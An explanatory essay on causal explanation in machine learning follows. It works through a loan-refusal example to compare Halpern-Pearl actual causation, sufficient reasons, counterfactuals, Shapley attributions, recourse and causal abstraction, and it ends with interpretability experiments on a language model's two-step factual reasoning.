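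In his 2015 version, Halpern restricts the alterations much further. While we change X, we may hold other variables only at their actual values. Part (b) then follows, so he drops it. For the refused applicant, holding D at its actual value of 1 and setting L to 0 leaves R at 1, so her low income is no longer a cause, and neither is her default. If we take both as X and set them to 0, R becomes 0, and no smaller set achieves this. The only cause is therefore the combination of the two, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

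The 2001 definition could not have produced this answer, because a cause under that definition always turns out to be a single fact. Halpern (2008) showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that this is not true of the 2005 version, although he and Pearl had thought it was.

### Which version suits a loan decision

Halpern claims only that a definition can be useful, not that anyone can prove one right. His 2015 version has one clear advantage for the applicant, which is that it distinguishes a program that refuses people for either of her faults from one that refuses them only for having both. She would have to fix both faults to be accepted by the first program, but only one to be accepted by the second. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, both faults are causes whichever program is used.

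The 2015 version also handles voting better. A random forest is a classifier made of many decision trees that vote on the output. Suppose that 17 of 19 trees vote to refuse an applicant and two vote to approve her. Under all versions, the two trees that voted to approve her did not cause the refusal. Now suppose the designers add a third possible output, "refer to an employee", which none of the trees chooses. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the two trees become causes of the refusal, because we may imagine eight of the other trees switching to "refer". That leaves nine votes for refusal, eight for referral and two for approval, so if one of the two trees also switched to "refer", refusal would no longer win. Halpern took this example from an election, where the result is just as strange. Under the 2015 version, a cause is any group of eight of the 17 trees, since eight is the smallest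 number that could have changed the result.

Approvals raise a similar problem. Suppose a program refuses people with a default unless they have a guarantor, and a woman with a clean record brings a guarantor anyway. Most people would deny that the guarantor got her the loan. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions he did, because we can imagine that she had a default. Under the 2015 version he is only part of a cause, together with her clean record, which is still slightly odd. Halpern's remedy, which he had developed earlier, is to rank situations by how normal they are and ignore imagined ones that are less normal than the actual one. Miller reported that people do the same in ordinary explanations.

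The older versions are closer to ordinary speech, though. If somebody asked whether the default had counted against the applicant, we would say yes, and "it was part of a cause" would sound pedantic. Halpern concedes that what people call causes are often parts of causes in his sense. A bank could therefore compute causes with the 2015 version and mention their parts in its letter, as long as it also explained how the parts combine.

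### A detail of the code

In many programming languages, a program that evaluates "A or B" checks A first and doesn't check B if A is true. If the lender's program checks income first, it refused our applicant without checking her default.

To represent this, we add a variable N, which is 1 if the program reaches the default check and finds a default. So N = 1 only if D = 1 and L = 0, and the refusal is R = max(L, N). In the applicant's case N is 0. If we hold it there and set L to 0, R becomes 0, so her low income alone is now a cause even under the 2015 version. Her default isn't part of any cause. Halpern builds the same model for a forest fire and finds that all three versions agree about it. In his better-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Billy's aim is perfect, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, so his throw is not a cause.

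If a programmer swapped the two checks, every applicant would get the same decision as before, but her default would replace her income as the only cause of her refusal. The letter that mentioned only her income is accurate with the original order and would be false after the swap, though it misleads her equally in both cases.

In the journal version, Halpern and Pearl accept that causes depend on the chosen model and call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". They think people should argue about which model represents what they care about. This is reasonable for forest fires. It is also reasonable for a program, even though the order of the checks is a fact about the code, because the engineer and the applicant care about different things. An engineer looking for a bug in the income check needs to know which check stopped the application. The applicant needs to know how decisions depend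 on her data, and the model without N represents that fully. A correct statement of the actual cause can fail to tell her this.

### What would have been enough

Another approach ignores the order of events and treats the program as a logical formula. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define a sufficient reason for a decision as a minimal set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are. Logicians call such a set a prime implicant of the formula. (*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) also uses prime implicants to explain predictions, and some writers call the results abductive explanations.)

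The refusal has two sufficient reasons, the applicant's low income and her default. This is similar to the 2005 answer, but the two methods differ under the lenient program. There, the 2005 method treats each fault as a cause, but neither is enough for a refusal by itself, so the only sufficient reason is the two faults together.

Darwiche and Hirth also hold that a program made a decision "because" of certain facts only if those facts are the single sufficient reason for it. In their example, a college applicant named Greg passed the entrance exam, had applied before and had work experience. The exam together with either of the other two facts was enough for admission, so they decline to say that he got in because of any particular set of facts. By this rule the bank may not write "because of your income" or "because of your income and your default" to our applicant. Ruling out the second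 wording seems right, since she could take it to mean that fixing one of the two would help.

They instead allow a more complicated sentence of the form "even if ... because ...". The bank could write that it would have refused her even if she had not defaulted, because her income is below 40,000, and even if her income were higher, because she had defaulted. Both halves are true, and together they give her everything the rule implies about her case.

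*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes a neural network that classifies pictures of 16 by 16 pixels as the digit 0 or 1. The network correctly classified one picture as a 0, and one sufficient reason for this consisted of only three white pixels out of 256. Any picture with those three white pixels gets the same classification, even if it looks nothing like a 0. Other pixels may also have mattered, because the picture may have other sufficient reasons that do not include these three.

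Sufficient reasons can be too specific when a variable has more than two values. Darwiche's example is a decision tree that outputs yes for a person aged 42 with a body mass index of 28. If a reason may only mention the person's own age and weight bands, it repeats them as "at least 40 years old, with an index from 27 up to 30". He therefore also allows weaker conditions that the person meets. The reason then becomes "at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25", which shows the person the thresholds. Similarly, "your income is below 40,000" is much more useful to our applicant than "your income is 35,000".

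For larger systems, the main obstacle is computation. Someone first has to convert the classifier into a logical formula, which Darwiche says is possible for decision trees, random forests, Bayesian networks and some types of neural networks. Even then, a single decision can have very many sufficient reasons.

A sufficient reason can also be ambiguous if some inputs affect others. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, imagines a bank that grants a loan if income plus five times savings is more than 225,000, where savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit. A man with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000. His total is 250,000, so he qualifies. If the bank tells him his income and deposit are enough, he may decide he doesn't need such high savings and spend 20,000. His total then falls to 150,000 and the bank refuses him.

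Beckers distinguishes two meanings of "enough". The man's income and deposit are weakly sufficient, because they lead to approval if nobody interferes with anything else. They are not directly sufficient, because that would require approval whatever happened to his savings. Prime implicants are sufficient in this direct sense. Beckers wants to keep the weaker statements, and proposes that an explanation should also name the variables that must not change. In this case the bank would add "provided you do not touch your savings" to its letter, which would prevent the mistake.

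### What would have changed the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) approaches the problem from the applicant's perspective. Its example explanation tells a loan applicant that the bank denied the loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered it if their income had been £45,000. All other variables stay the same, and the explanation ideally describes the smallest change that would alter the decision, which the paper calls finding the "closest possible world".

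For our applicant, the closest world in which she gets the loan is one where she earns 40,000 and has no default. The bank could find this out by trying different inputs, without explaining or even understanding how the program works internally. Wachter and colleagues consider this a major advantage, because banks want to protect trade secrets and most people could not follow the program's internal logic.

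As with the single row of the table of interventions, she can tell that she needs both changes only if she knows that this is the smallest change. But "smallest" is imprecise when there are several ways to get a loan. If someone could qualify by either earning 5,000 more or borrowing 10,000 less, there is no natural unit for comparing the two. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open, and often prefer to give people several counterfactuals, taking into account what each person can change.

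*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that we can compute counterfactuals from sufficient reasons, and vice versa. If we choose at least one fact from every sufficient reason for a decision, and include no redundant facts, we get a minimal set of facts whose change can reverse the decision. Logicians call this set a contrastive explanation. The applicant's low income and her default are each a sufficient reason, so both would have to change to reverse the decision.

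*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives a richer example, in which a college rejects an applicant with a low test score, medium grades, a failed essay and a failed interview. The rejection has two sufficient reasons, one combining the test score, grades and interview, and the other combining the essay and interview. The interview appears in both, so passing it would be enough to get in. Otherwise, the applicant would need a better essay and either a better test score or better grades.

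It follows that a fact appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. A bicycle that never affects the decision will appear in neither kind of explanation. It also follows that anyone who wants the network to classify the picture of the 0 differently has to change at least one of the three white pixels, whatever else they change.

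The contrastive explanation for our applicant is the same pair that counts as the cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. The two match because, when a model contains only inputs that do not affect each other and one output that depends on them, his definition reduces to finding a minimal set of inputs whose change reverses the output. Beckers notes that very different causal notions become indistinguishable under this assumption of independence, and warns that the assumption rarely holds in real life.

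### The answers side by side

| Method | Answer for the refused applicant | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither fault | Would fixing this one thing have got me the loan? |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 versions | Low income is a cause, and so is the default | Did this count against me? |
| Halpern, 2015 version | Low income and the default together | Which facts, taken together, did the refusal depend on? |
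| Sufficient reasons | Low income alone, or the default alone | What is enough to get me refused? |
| Counterfactual explanation | An income of 40,000 and no default | What would have had to be different? |

These answers don't contradict each other, because "cause" means something different in each row. If the applicant wants to try again next year, she needs the counterfactual. If she learns that the default belongs to someone with the same name, she needs the sufficient reasons, which show that correcting the record alone will not overturn the refusal. An official who suspects that the bank penalizes people for old defaults needs the 2005 version, because the but-for test would miss every applicant who also had a low income and so understate how often defaults count against people.

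For a rule with two inputs, the bank can answer all five questions in one letter: "Your income is below 40,000 and you have a default on record. Either is enough for a refusal, so we could approve you only if both changed." No letter can do this for a system with thousands of inputs, so the bank has to decide which question to answer. The usual alternative is a feature attribution, which gives each input a score, but the applicant could not tell from two equal scores whether she had to fix one problem or both. Halpern and Pearl also have a separate definition of explanation, which depends on what the listener already knows.

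### When the output is partly random

In the examples so far, the same application always leads to the same decision. A chatbot's word choice usually involves a random draw, so a customer who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. Should we count the random draw among the causes of an answer?

The position paper *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) treats a neural network as a causal model whose layers and outputs are endogenous. The exogenous variables are the particular input and any outside randomness, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. But Halpern and Pearl's definition allows only endogenous variables to be causes. In their example of a fire, oxygen cannot be a cause if the model leaves it in the background. If we combined their definition with Karimi's model, neither the customer's question nor the draw could cause the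 answer. We can solve this as we did for the applicant's income, by adding an endogenous variable for each whose value comes from outside.

Suppose the refused applicant tells the bank's chatbot about her finances, including her default, and asks whether she would get a loan now. The chatbot has written "Approval is", and the next word has a 70% chance of being "unlikely", a 2% chance of being "certain" and a 28% chance of being "possible". The program generates a random number r between 0 and 1. It writes "unlikely" if r is below 0.70, "certain" if r is from 0.70 up to 0.72, and "possible" otherwise. The number is 0.71, so the chatbot tells her that approval is certain.

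If r had been 0.50, the word would have been "unlikely", so the draw is a but-for cause. The same is true for every word that had a probability below 100%, so mentioning the draw is usually as uninformative as mentioning oxygen when explaining a fire. It is worth mentioning when the word was improbable, as it was here. The draw also explains why two customers who type exactly the same thing get different replies, because it is the only difference between the two cases.

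It is harder to say whether something in her message caused the word. Suppose that if she had not mentioned her default, the probabilities would have been 60% for "unlikely", 5% for "certain" and 35% for "possible". The range for "certain" would run from 0.60 to 0.65, so with r still at 0.71, the chatbot would have written "possible". Mentioning her default was therefore a but-for cause of the word "certain", even though it made that word less likely.

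Now suppose the program puts "certain" at the start of the scale instead, writing it if r is below 0.02, and that r was 0.01. Without the mention of the default, the range for "certain" would extend to 0.05, and the program would still write "certain". In this program, mentioning the default did not cause the word. The two programs give every word the same probability after every message, so nobody could tell them apart by chatting with them.

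A program can also draw a word by adding a separate random amount to each word's score and choosing the highest total. If the scores are the logarithms of the probabilities and the random amounts come from a suitable distribution, this again gives the same probabilities. Without the mention of the default, "certain" would have been 2.5 times as likely, "possible" 1.25 times as likely, and "unlikely" less likely than before. Since "certain" already had the highest total and would gain the most, it would still be chosen. With this method, a change that favours the chosen word over all its rivals can never replace it. That is a good reason to build chatbots this way, but it doesn't show that a given chatbot uses this method.

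To answer such questions, Karimi describes a standard procedure, which is to work out the exogenous values from what actually happened, make the intervention, and compute the new result with the same exogenous values. Simply running the edited message again would produce "certain" 5% of the time. That rate measures the chatbot's general tendency after that message, not whether this particular answer depended on the mention of the default.

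Karimi argues more generally that the true causal model is both necessary and sufficient for accurate and complete answers to the questions people ask of explainable AI. The sufficiency claim adds little, because he defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true model. But the necessity claim fits the chatbot example, where the probabilities alone were not enough to determine what caused the word.

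Each word the program draws becomes part of the input for the next, so one improbable draw early in a long answer can change everything after it. To explain later what its chatbot told a customer, a bank therefore has to keep the random numbers, or the starting value that generated them, along with the conversation.

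## Causes in the model and causes in the world

Suppose the refused applicant lost her job last spring. The lost wages brought her income for the year down to 35,000, and she then missed payments, which led to the default. If she asks why the bank refused her, two answers are true. The program refused her because her form showed a low income and a default, and she had both because she lost her job.

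Suppose the form also has a box for unemployment, which the rule never uses. If a clerk unticks the box, the program still refuses her, but if she had kept her job, she would have got the loan. Losing her job is therefore a cause of the refusal, although the tick in the box is not. The two are easy to confuse because a bank's records use the word "unemployed" for both.

### Dividing up a refusal

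The most popular kind of feature attribution uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing winnings among players who earned them together. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that we can ask how far an input is responsible for an output only after choosing an alternative value for that input. The usual choice is an average over past cases, so each applicant is compared with a typical one.

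Suppose half of the bank's past applicants were unemployed with a low income and a default, and the other half had none of the three. If we count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, the average output is 1/2. Our applicant's output is 1, so the attribution has to divide a difference of 1/2 among her three inputs.

To do this, we fix the facts about her one at a time and work out the expected output after each step. Each fact gets credit for the change it makes. Because the change depends on which facts we have already fixed, Shapley's rule takes the average over all possible orders. As a formula, the share of input i is

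φ(i) = sum over all sets T without i of [v(T with i) − v(T)] / [n × C(n−1, |T|)]

where v(T) is the expected output when we have fixed the facts in T, n is the number of inputs, and C(n−1, |T|) is the number of sets of the same size as T that leave out i.

To use the formula, we have to choose what to assume about the facts we have not fixed yet. Conditional attribution averages over past applicants who share the fixed facts. Interventional attribution sets the fixed facts by hand and draws the rest from all past applicants, whether or not the combination is realistic.

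| Facts fixed so far | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Low income | 1 | 1 |
| Default | 1 | 1 |
| Unemployment | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any two, or all three | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the row for unemployment. Every unemployed person in the records also had a low income and a default, so once we know the applicant is unemployed, we can be sure of the refusal. But ticking the unemployment box on a randomly chosen form does not change the two facts the rule uses, so the expected output stays at 1/2.

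Under conditional attribution, whichever fact we fix first raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and the other two add nothing. Each fact comes first in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of 1/2, which is 1/6.

Under interventional attribution, unemployment never adds anything, so it gets 0. Whichever of income and default we fix first adds 1/2. Each comes before the other in three of the six orders, so each gets 1/4.

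With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets of facts to consider, so the software that banks and researchers use estimates the shares from a sample of those sets.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and his co-authors think only the interventional shares are right. In their example, a program outputs its first input, and the second input always has the same value as the first. Conditional attribution gives half the credit to the second input, even though the program ignores it.

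They trace the mistake to confusing observing that an input has a certain value with setting it to that value. To clarify what setting an input means, they distinguish a person's real features from the inputs fed into the algorithm. We can change an input without changing the person, so the other inputs keep the values they would have had anyway, as the interventional calculation assumes. The only causal knowledge we need is that the inputs cause the output, so it doesn't matter how jobs, incomes and debts affect each other in real life.

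The dispute extends to SHAP, a widely used attribution package. Its designers, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, justified it with conditional averages, but these are hard to compute, so the software used interventional averages as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the package by estimating the conditional averages more accurately. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional averages were the right choice all along and that these changes made the package worse.

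They also ran experiments on linear models, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. They defined the right answer as an input's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what interventional attribution computes for a linear model. Interventional attribution came much closer to this answer than conditional attribution did, both on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of people's movements. Because the definition guaranteed that interventional attribution would do better, the experiments add little to the argument.

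There is also a serious case for conditional attribution. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of these methods, Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that the interventional calculation tests a model on inputs that never occur in the data. In our example, it runs the program on an applicant with a low income but no default, and the bank has never had such an applicant. The written rule still gives a sensible answer, but a trained network might output almost anything because it has learned nothing about such people. Karimi makes the same objection to LIME, another attribution method that changes inputs independently of each other.

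Suppose the lender trains two networks on its past applicants, and one learns to use only income while the other uses only unemployment. Both make the same decision for everyone in the records. Interventional attribution gives the whole 1/2 to income in one network and to unemployment in the other. Conditional attribution gives 1/6 to each of the three inputs in both networks. To find out which network will refuse an unemployed person with a good income and no debts, an engineer needs the interventional shares. A researcher studying which facts go together with refusals may prefer the conditional ones, because which fact each network relied on was an accident of training.

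*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the right choice depends on the application. A different method does better in each of its two examples, one from credit risk and one from biology. Some researchers have looked for a compromise that keeps the interventional calculation but allows only realistic combinations of inputs.

For a refusal letter, the interventional shares are better, because the letter is about what the program did. If the bank told the applicant that unemployment accounted for a third of the difference, it would be misdescribing its program. Conditional attribution doesn't answer the question about her life either. Unemployment would get 1/6 whether losing her job led to the default or the other way round, since the records would look the same.

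Interventional shares have weaknesses too. They are the same for the lenient program that refuses only people with both faults. They also depend on who else applied. If nine in ten past applicants had been like her, her income and default would each get a share of only 0.05, although the program would have treated her the same way.

### Advice that changes more than one thing

Most refused applicants want to know what to do next. Researchers use the term "recourse" for a way to get an unfavourable decision reversed. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, warn against using counterfactual explanations as advice, because these explanations describe the situation a person needs to reach but not how to reach it.

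Their main example is a bank with the same rule as in Beckers's example, under which income plus five times savings must reach 225,000. A man earns 75,000 and has savings of 25,000, so his total is 200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are an income of 100,000 with the same savings, or savings of 30,000 with the same income. But people in this example save 30% of what they earn. If the man gets a raise of 10,000, his savings grow by 3,000, and his total rises by 10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = 25,000, which brings it to 225,000. If the bank told him to earn 25,000 more, it would be asking for two and a half times the raise he needs.

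Side effects can also make advice fail. Suppose the job that pays 100,000 is in an expensive city, where the higher rent takes 5,000 out of his savings. His new total is 100,000 + 5 × 20,000 = 200,000, the same as before, so the bank refuses him again even though he did what the letter said.

Karimi and colleagues prove that following a counterfactual will generally bring someone to the situation it describes only if the inputs they change don't affect the program's other inputs. The counterfactual can still be useful when this condition fails, because people may get the loan even if they end up in a different situation. The man with the 30% habit, for example, would qualify easily on an income of 100,000.

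They propose searching instead for the easiest action that works once we include its consequences. The man has 2,500 more in savings than 30% of his income, and we treat this difference as particular to him. To predict what a raise would do for him, we change his income, keep the 2,500 and compute his new savings. We used the same procedure to find out what the chatbot would have written with the same random number.

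The kind of action someone takes also matters. If the man borrows money from his family, the loan adds to his savings and he can keep saving 30% of his income, so the bank shouldn't assume that the loan replaces his regular saving. Some inputs can change only indirectly. Nobody can decide to have a better credit score, but it may improve after a raise.

Karimi and colleagues tried their method on German credit data. A program had classified a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 as a risky customer. The nearest counterfactual changed only his age, so he would have had to wait six years. Their method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. By their measure, this would take 42% less effort. For 50 people whom the programs had turned down, advice based on counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than theirs with one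 type of program and 65% more with another.

These savings are only calculated, though, because no customer acted on the advice. The team estimated the causal links by fitting straight lines to the data, then used the same links to calculate whether the advice would work. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the true causal model of the world, which is rarely known. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a later method that requires only knowledge of which variables affect which, but offers a high probability of success instead of a guarantee.

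### Karimi's six questions

In his 2026 position paper, Karimi extends the argument from advice to explanations in general. He thinks researchers disagree about explanations because they have not looked for the causal model that would show which ones are correct. He sorts what people ask into six questions, which we can apply to the lender.

| Karimi's question | An example from the lender |
|---|---|
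| What explains the distribution of the data? | Why do low incomes and defaults go together? |
| What underlying factors generate the data? | Do people default because they lose their jobs? |
| How does the model transform inputs into outputs? | What does the program do with income and defaults? |
| How do its internal mechanisms function? | Which check does it run first? |
| Why does it make a specific decision? | Why did it refuse this applicant? |
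| Why would the decision differ if the input had been different? | Would it approve her without the default? |

He claims in two theorems that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for answering these questions. Anyone who has the true model can answer all six, and anyone using a different model will get at least one wrong.

Sufficiency follows almost directly from his definition of a correct answer as whatever the true causal model predicts. Beyond that, the proof needs only the standard fact that a full causal model determines what we will observe, what an intervention will do, and what would have happened otherwise.

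The proof of necessity also assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. If a bank's model differs from the true one, it must therefore answer at least one question differently, and that answer is by definition wrong. So the theorem follows in one step from the definition and the assumption. The assumption is plausible, though, since even the two chatbot programs with identical probabilities gave different answers to a what-if question.

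Karimi denies that this is a tautology and calls his result a "normative ideal". He compares it with the best possible classifier, a theoretical limit that engineers try to approach although they rarely know what it is. The comparison is reasonable, but it works better for questions about the program than for questions about the world. Engineers can count a classifier's mistakes on examples with known answers, and the bank can check a claim about its program by entering different inputs. But the bank cannot rerun the applicant's year to see what would have happened if she had kept her job.

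The necessity theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because a model that is wrong on one question may still be right on the others. For example, a model of the lender's program that puts the two checks in the wrong order still predicts every decision correctly, even though it misrepresents the internal mechanism.

Not every question requires a causal model of the world. Karimi himself distinguishes between the model of the world, which answers the first two questions, and the model of the program, which answers the next two. The bank needs only the program to answer the applicant's questions about what it did with her form, as Janzing and colleagues argued. It can answer them fully without knowing why anyone defaults. But Karimi groups "How can I change my loan rejection?" with these questions, and the man with the raise needed both models to answer it.

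Karimi admits that the true model of the world is hard to find. An unmeasured factor may influence two variables and make it look as if one causes the other, and several causal models often fit the same data equally well. He therefore recommends approximate models built from what experts already know, and accepts that explanations based on correlations may be good enough for spotting patterns or biases. He adds that even a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would be no use to people until someone translated it into terms they understand.

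### Explanations in terms of concepts

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, attempt this translation. They explain a classifier's outputs in terms of concepts, which are features that people have words for, such as grey hair or glasses. Their method needs three things besides the classifier:

- a list of concepts, with examples that somebody has labelled
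- a causal model of how the concepts affect each other in the world
- a generator that can redraw an image to match a changed set of concepts

They tested it on a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, with a neural network that classifies people as young or old. To find out whether grey hair affects the classification, they used the generator to give someone grey hair and had the network classify the new picture. Among people without grey hair whom the network had classified as young, this changed the output to "old" for 58% of the men but only 18% of the women. Adding glasses almost never changed the output.

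The causal model matters when one concept affects others. In the team's model, being old makes grey hair and glasses more likely. For one photograph of a young woman, the generator drew four older versions of her, one for each combination of having or lacking grey hair and glasses. The network classified all of them as old except the one with neither feature. Weighting the four versions by how likely they were, the team calculated a 12% chance that the network would have classified her as old if she had been old. When they ignored the causal links and changed only her age, the chance was zero.

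Their results can differ greatly from those of older methods. TCAV, a method that measures whether a concept pushes a network's internal calculations towards an output, ranked arched eyebrows as the feature that most helped a person get classified as attractive, with a score of 0.995 out of 1 for women. In the causal framework, adding arched eyebrows changed the output for only 3% of young women. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV was picking up other features that often go with arched eyebrows. But the gap is not all due to causation, because TCAV counts every push towards the output, however small, while the 3% figure counts only changes that reverse the output.

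All three extra parts can introduce errors. The pictures with grey hair were noticeably worse in quality, which may have influenced the network. The generator has only two age categories, "young" and "old", so when it changes some other feature of a person who counts as young but is close to old, it may also make them look younger. If the network's output then switches from "old" to "young", the explanation would wrongly attribute the switch to the other feature. The team used a language model to set the direction of many of the causal links. They also trained the classifier and the generator on the same photographs, so if two features happened to occur together in them, both might fail to distinguish the two, and the explanation would not reveal the problem.

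A decision based on a loan form is easier to explain than one based on a photograph, because income and default are already concepts and the bank needs no generator. The bank still needs the causal model, which is the hardest part to get right. Bjøru and colleagues warn that two causal models can fit the same data yet give opposite explanations, each with complete certainty.

This can happen with our applicant. In one model, losing a job causes both a low income and a default. If she had kept her job, she would have had neither, and the program would have approved her. In another model, the default comes first, an employer who checks credit records dismisses her because of it, and her income then falls. If she had kept her job, she would still have had the default, and the program would have refused her. Both models fit the bank's records perfectly, because every past applicant had either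 all three problems or none. We know which model is true only because we stated it at the start of the example, but the bank would have to ask her what happened.

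## Causes inside a neural network

The bank can rerun its network as often as it likes, though it can't rerun the applicant's year. It can stop a run halfway, read and overwrite any number inside the network, and let the run continue. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who study the weather, brains or economies can't intervene with anything like the same precision.

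Engineers therefore have access to every cause inside a network, but they can't necessarily explain what it does. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a tiny network whose output switches to "true" if someone changes one hidden value from −0.34 to 1.34. The hidden value passes the but-for test, but we learn nothing from this unless we know what −0.34 stands for. A large network has billions of such values. Karimi counts research on the inside of networks as a rare case in which people have found the exact causes. He adds that nobody can follow so many of them, so researchers have to group them into variables that people understand.

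### When a network follows a rule

The small loan network from earlier makes the same decisions as the written rule. It computes a score, 2 × h1 + h2, where h1 depends on income and h2 on the default, and it refuses the loan if the score is above 0. The network may still work differently from the rule, because two programs can reach the same decisions by different steps.

Geiger and colleagues use the term causal abstraction for the case in which a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. To check for it, we first match each variable in the simple model with a group of values inside the network. The groups may not overlap, and we may ignore some values altogether. We then write a translation that turns the numbers in each group into a value of the simple variable. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that we can translate,

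translation of (network after i) = simple model after (translation of i)

We get the same result whether we change the network and translate the outcome, or translate the change and make it in the simple model.

In the loan network, h1 corresponds to "low income", h2 to "default" and the score to "refused". Any number above 0 means yes, and 0 means no. If we set h1 to 0 during the applicant's run, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.7, which is still a refusal. The same change in the written rule sets "low income" to no and leaves "default" at yes, so the result is also a refusal. The network and the rule agree in every other case too, so the rule is an exact abstraction of the network.

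The translation is a better explanation because it omits that h1 was 0.15. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, the bank would still have refused the applicant if h1 had been 0.2.

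Some interventions on the network have no translation into the written rule. For example, if we set h1 to −1, the score is −1.3 and the applicant gets the loan despite her default, which the rule would never allow. This doesn't count against the abstraction, because no income produces a negative h1.

### Adding three numbers

An interchange intervention tests an abstraction without inserting impossible values, because the values come from another run. We run the network on one input but replace part of its internal state with the state that part had on a different input.

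Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. A person would probably add the first two and then add the third. Suppose the network does the same, and a certain group of its neurons holds the sum of the first two. We can test this as follows:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The answer is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the state of the group, which should stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
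3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but insert the saved state.
4. Check that the answer is now 9 + 3 = 12.

A single result of 12 doesn't show that the group holds the first number plus the second. We would also get 12 if it held the second plus the third (1 + 11) or the first plus the third (10 + 2), because each number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first. If we instead take the state from a run on (4, 6, 9), the three hypotheses predict different results (13, 16 and 15). Geiger and colleagues require the right answer for every pair of inputs, a million pairs in this case. They also require the same kind of test for the neurons that hold the third number.

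If the network passes all these tests, we know that the group carries the sum of the first two numbers and that the rest of the network uses it as that sum. Older methods show less. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read a piece of information from a network's internal state, but Geiger and colleagues show that a probe can find information the network never uses. A feature attribution would give the group a number for its contribution to the answer, but wouldn't show what the group adds together.

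Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of interchanges after which the network and the simple model give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the simple model as an exact abstraction of the network if the accuracy is 100%, and as an approximate one if it is lower.

A high percentage can be misleading when there are only two possible outputs. Suppose an engineer wrongly believes that a neuron with no effect on the loan decision represents low income. She tests this on the past applicants from the earlier example, half of whom had both a low income and a default and half neither. When she inserts the neuron's state from one applicant into another's run, the decision never changes. This matches the rule's prediction except when the state comes from someone with a low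 income and goes to someone with a clean record. That happens in a quarter of the pairs, so the neuron scores 75%.

In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". One network, based on the widely used language model BERT, was right 88% of the time. The other, which had an older design, was right 46% of the time. The team then searched both networks for the intermediate steps of a logical procedure that solves the task, such as working out how the two objects in the sentences are related. They found some of these steps in the better network and none in the weaker one. This suggests that the better network succeeded at least partly by following the procedure, which its accuracy alone could not have shown.

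### From Dallas to Austin

For most of what a language model does, nobody has a procedure to look for. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic therefore started by tracing what happened inside a model, then described what they found. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It might have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then Austin as the capital of Texas.

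Single neurons are of little use in answering this, because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. The team therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's layers of neurons. This network uses a much larger set of units, 30 million in this case, but only a few are active at a time. The team calls these units features, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or a place.

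The team then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer, removed the weaker connections, and grouped similar features by hand. In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for "capital" to activate others that make the model more likely to write "Austin".

The diagram describes the second network, so the team had to check it against the original model. They first suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

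To swap the middle step, they first gave the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Then they went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. But the experiment doesn't show that the usual answer depends entirely on the middle step. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so the model uses a direct route and the two-step route at the same time. If either route were enough by itself, neither would pass the but-for test, just as with the applicant's low income and her default.

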